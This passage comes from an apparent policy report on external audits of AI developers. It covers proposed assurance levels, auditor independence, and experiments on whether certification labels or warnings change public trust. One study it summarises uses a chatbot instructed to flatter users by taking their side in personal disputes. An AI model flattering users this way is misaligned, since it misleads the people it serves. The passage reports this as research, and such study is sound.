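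| 3. High | Examine any system or decision over several years | The company has run no large training project in secret | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Monitor continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed limit even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

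The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its January 2026 estimate was that the second level would become practical by the middle of the year. The third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and the paper describes both dates as uncertain. The fourth is meant for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

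METR's work at Anthropic this autumn had some features of the second level, including months of internal data and interviews with staff. But that level also requires published terms and a waiting period before people move between a company and its auditor, and METR had recently hired someone from Anthropic. METR's agreements also gave it nothing like the authority of the third level, where the auditor can look at whatever it chooses.

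Several of the proposals would address faults that the European audits have exposed. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. No audit under Article 37 could reach the third level, because the company pays for it. Under the proposal, a finding would also lapse when the model or its safeguards changed significantly, because a yearly report could otherwise describe a chatbot that its developer has since replaced several times.

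The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accounting profession, with standards approved by the government. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Such a body might have told the European auditors whether they could skip the duties under investigation. The Commission had not ruled on this when Albert wrote in December 2025, after two rounds of audits.

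None of this is law. The paper suggests that governments could encourage audits by requiring them from companies that want public contracts, and by telling AI companies which risks their insurance must cover. Those incentives would be weak for a company that does not need government contracts. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. They also know better than most people what a company can withhold from an assessor who has only a few weeks.

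## Experiments and surveys on whether audits increase public trust

Few people will read Anthropic's 186-page risk report or an audit of Facebook under Article 37. Most would learn of an audit from a line in the news or a badge on a website. Researchers studying the public's response have mostly tested badges, with conflicting results. A badge shows that a system passed but omits everything else the auditor wrote.

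### Certification labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test using a real Swiss label for digital services. Companies seeking the label apply for an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, representative of the country in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in both systems and their willingness to use them from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the same systems again as if they had the label. In the high-stakes cases, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the AI from 53 to 61. In the low-stakes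 cases, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. People still trusted high-stakes AI with the label less than low-stakes AI without it.

The true effect is probably smaller. Everyone saw the label, so there was no control group. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. People who had just said yes may have raised their second rating to be consistent.

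Three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) showed a label to some people and not to others. In the first, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job through an invented screening tool. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label trusted the tool 0.8 to 1 point more on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use such tools rose by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, the label raised trust by 1.5 to 2.6 points, and a label that listed the EU's seven guidelines for trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one.

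The third experiment deserves the most weight because its 846 participants were chosen to represent the British population. The label raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point and intention to use by about half a point. Its effect was about the same for music recommendations as for job applications, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no such gain. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and investing some of it through a bank's adviser. One group got an automated adviser with no information about quality checks. A second group was told that TÜV, an agency Germans know from car inspections, had certified the software, and a third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed its results. The fourth group got a human adviser.

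Average trust in the automated adviser was 3.16 out of 5 with no quality check, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. People invested an average of about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively. The differences in both measures could easily be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the median investment, which was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it, but this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

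The studies used different scales, so the last column of the table gives each change as a share of the scale's full length.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 in Switzerland | Before and after learning of a label | +9% (high stakes), +7% (low stakes) |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128, mostly in Germany | Label or no label | +14% to +16% |
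| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232, mostly in Germany | Plain or detailed label, or none | +26% to +44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 in the UK | Label or a statement that there was none | +13% to +17% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 in Germany | TÜV certificate or no information | −2.5%, within chance |

The wording may explain part of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues showed people a label with the words "trustworthy AI" and then asked whether they trusted the system, which nearly gave them the answer. In the British experiment, they also stated that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", so some of the gap in trust may reflect suspicion of those systems rather than confidence in the labelled one.

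Tausch and colleagues, by contrast, told people that TÜV had checked the software against the necessary standards but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. This wording is much closer to what a careful auditor writes. The pymetrics auditors, for instance, attached a long list of exclusions to their finding. If the caveat removed the effect, an audit that honestly states its limits will improve a company's reputation less than a vague badge will. But the experiments also differed in product and sample, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

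Another possibility, which Tausch and colleagues take from research on website seals, is that labels help only when trust is low to begin with. That fits the Swiss results but not the British ones. In the British results, people trusted high-stakes systems somewhat less than low-stakes ones, but the label made about the same difference to both.

### Who should test AI

Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation with no vested interest. Neither de Almeida's team nor Tausch's varied the auditor, so their experiments cannot show how much independence matters to people who see a label. A well-known name doesn't guarantee an effect. TÜV's certificate made no difference, while a label from an unnamed "foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness" raised trust in Britain.

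In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, asked US adults more directly who should test the safety of AI systems before release. In their survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. People could choose more than one, so many who chose independent experts presumably chose other testers too.

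Other polls show a smaller lead for outsiders. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes new ways of governing AI, surveyed 2,036 Americans and found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern it, only six points more than trusted technology companies, while 35% trusted the federal government. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, Americans preferred international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies for deciding how advanced AI develops. Both sponsors have an interest in the results, and both polls asked about governing AI, which is a much bigger job than testing it.

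People's preferences also look weaker when they have to make trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Putting the government in charge instead of technology firms had only about a quarter of that effect. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment did not offer independent auditors as an option, so it did not measure support for them.

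None of this shows that publishing an audit makes people trust the company. A buyer who insists that her own mechanic inspect a used car usually does so because she distrusts the dealer, and a clean report may persuade her to buy the car without changing her opinion of him. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest something similar is true of AI, because people who trusted technology firms were neither more nor less likely than others to want regulation.

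The polls also asked about independent experts in general. Many of the auditors who examine AI products are firms that the developer chose and paid, and the 72% who want independent testing may not consider them independent.

Trust can also change for reasons that have little to do with audits. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, before METR published its first full review of a company's safety argument that October. In June 2026, about a month after METR's report on four companies, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found in a survey of 3,152 adults that trust in AI was still low and had hardly changed in a year, although more people were using it. Most respondents had probably never heard of METR, so this is not evidence that its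 work failed to persuade them.

### Admitting faults

Companies that commission a review have to decide whether to let the reviewers publish bad news. Publishing the faults they find may make the report more believable, which is why Huppert preferred suppliers who admit to small failings. It may also give critics material and lower trust, as Huppert thought had happened with the DeepMind Health panel.

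In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to learning of one specific fault in a chatbot. They analysed responses from 2,610 people who had each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group read a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do.

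The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

The warnings did not reliably change how much the chatbot influenced people. People who read the warnings were about as convinced they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise, as people who did not. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. But the result fits O'Neill's observation that people often keep relying on things they say they distrust, and it is a reason to be wary of studies that measure only stated trust.

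Admitting a fault seems to reduce trust in a product slightly. A fault that has already hurt people may reduce it far more. At the end of their experiment, Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the groups by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the researchers had said that market conditions were partly responsible. Customers who had lost money would probably care little about an earlier certificate.

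Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether candour makes a source more believable. Their warning appeared in an anonymous banner and described an unrepaired fault. The panel's security report on Streams, by contrast, named its authors, listed 11 faults and came with the company's promise to fix them.

The two arguments are also compatible, because they concern trust in different things. Readers who learn that a chatbot flatters its users should trust the chatbot less, but may trust the auditor who reported it more. Whether they trust the company more depends on whether they give it credit for publishing the report. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of a real company's audit, one that reports the faults and one that omits them, and asking separately how much they trust the product, the auditor and the company. They could then track whether people keep using the product.

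Research on website seals, the badges online shops display to show that somebody has checked them, suggests why a spotless endorsement can be risky. In an experiment with 757 people, *Why So Skeptical?* found that shoppers who were sceptical of a seal suspected manipulation, mistrusted the business more and felt less protected. An AI company could provoke the same reaction with a glowing audit from a firm it hired. The comparison is limited because a full audit report, unlike a seal, contains methods and results that an expert can criticise. The experiment also does not show that admitting faults would have reassured anyone.

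### Trust that is not deserved

The experiments with labels also show that a few sentences saying a panel of experts approved an AI system can raise trust in it, even if no audit took place. De Almeida and colleagues invented all the systems they described. The participants had no reason to suspect this, and it was sensible of them to trust a system more after reading that experts had approved it. But they had no way to check, so a dishonest company could probably raise trust by making the same claim.

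Fake trust marks seem to fool some people. Amtivo, which sells certification, showed British people ten real trust marks and three it had invented, and claims that one in three people were fooled by the invented ones. Amtivo has a commercial interest in making people worry about fake marks, and recognising a logo in a survey is different from relying on it.

A genuine label can also mislead people who think it covers more than it does. Under "reliability", the Swiss label requires a company to do things like keep its service running, but it does not require an AI's answers to be correct. Yet a label with that criterion raised people's trust in AI used for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans, where a wrong answer can do great harm. Some of Scharowski and colleagues' 12 interviewees noticed this and warned that a label without figures on accuracy could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the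 12 thought that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

In the 1990s, accountants began to offer WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but research cited by Tausch and colleagues found that shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good.

People may also overestimate how well they understand a system. In the German experiment, participants who read only a short description of the mathematical proof felt surer that they knew how the adviser worked and what its limits were, but they did not trust it more. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their own warnings might have given users a false sense of understanding, which other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice.

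Tausch and colleagues expected certified and verified advisers to lose more trust than other advisers after a bad investment, because people would feel let down, but found no clear evidence that they did. A company that oversells an audit may therefore lose no more trust than other companies when something goes wrong.

One company's audit label may reduce trust in its competitors. In the British experiment, people who had seen a labelled system placed less trust in the competence of an unlabelled one, although the missing label was the only bad thing they had learned about it. That would put pressure on other companies to get audited, which is useful if the audits are demanding. If an easy audit earns the same label, it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.
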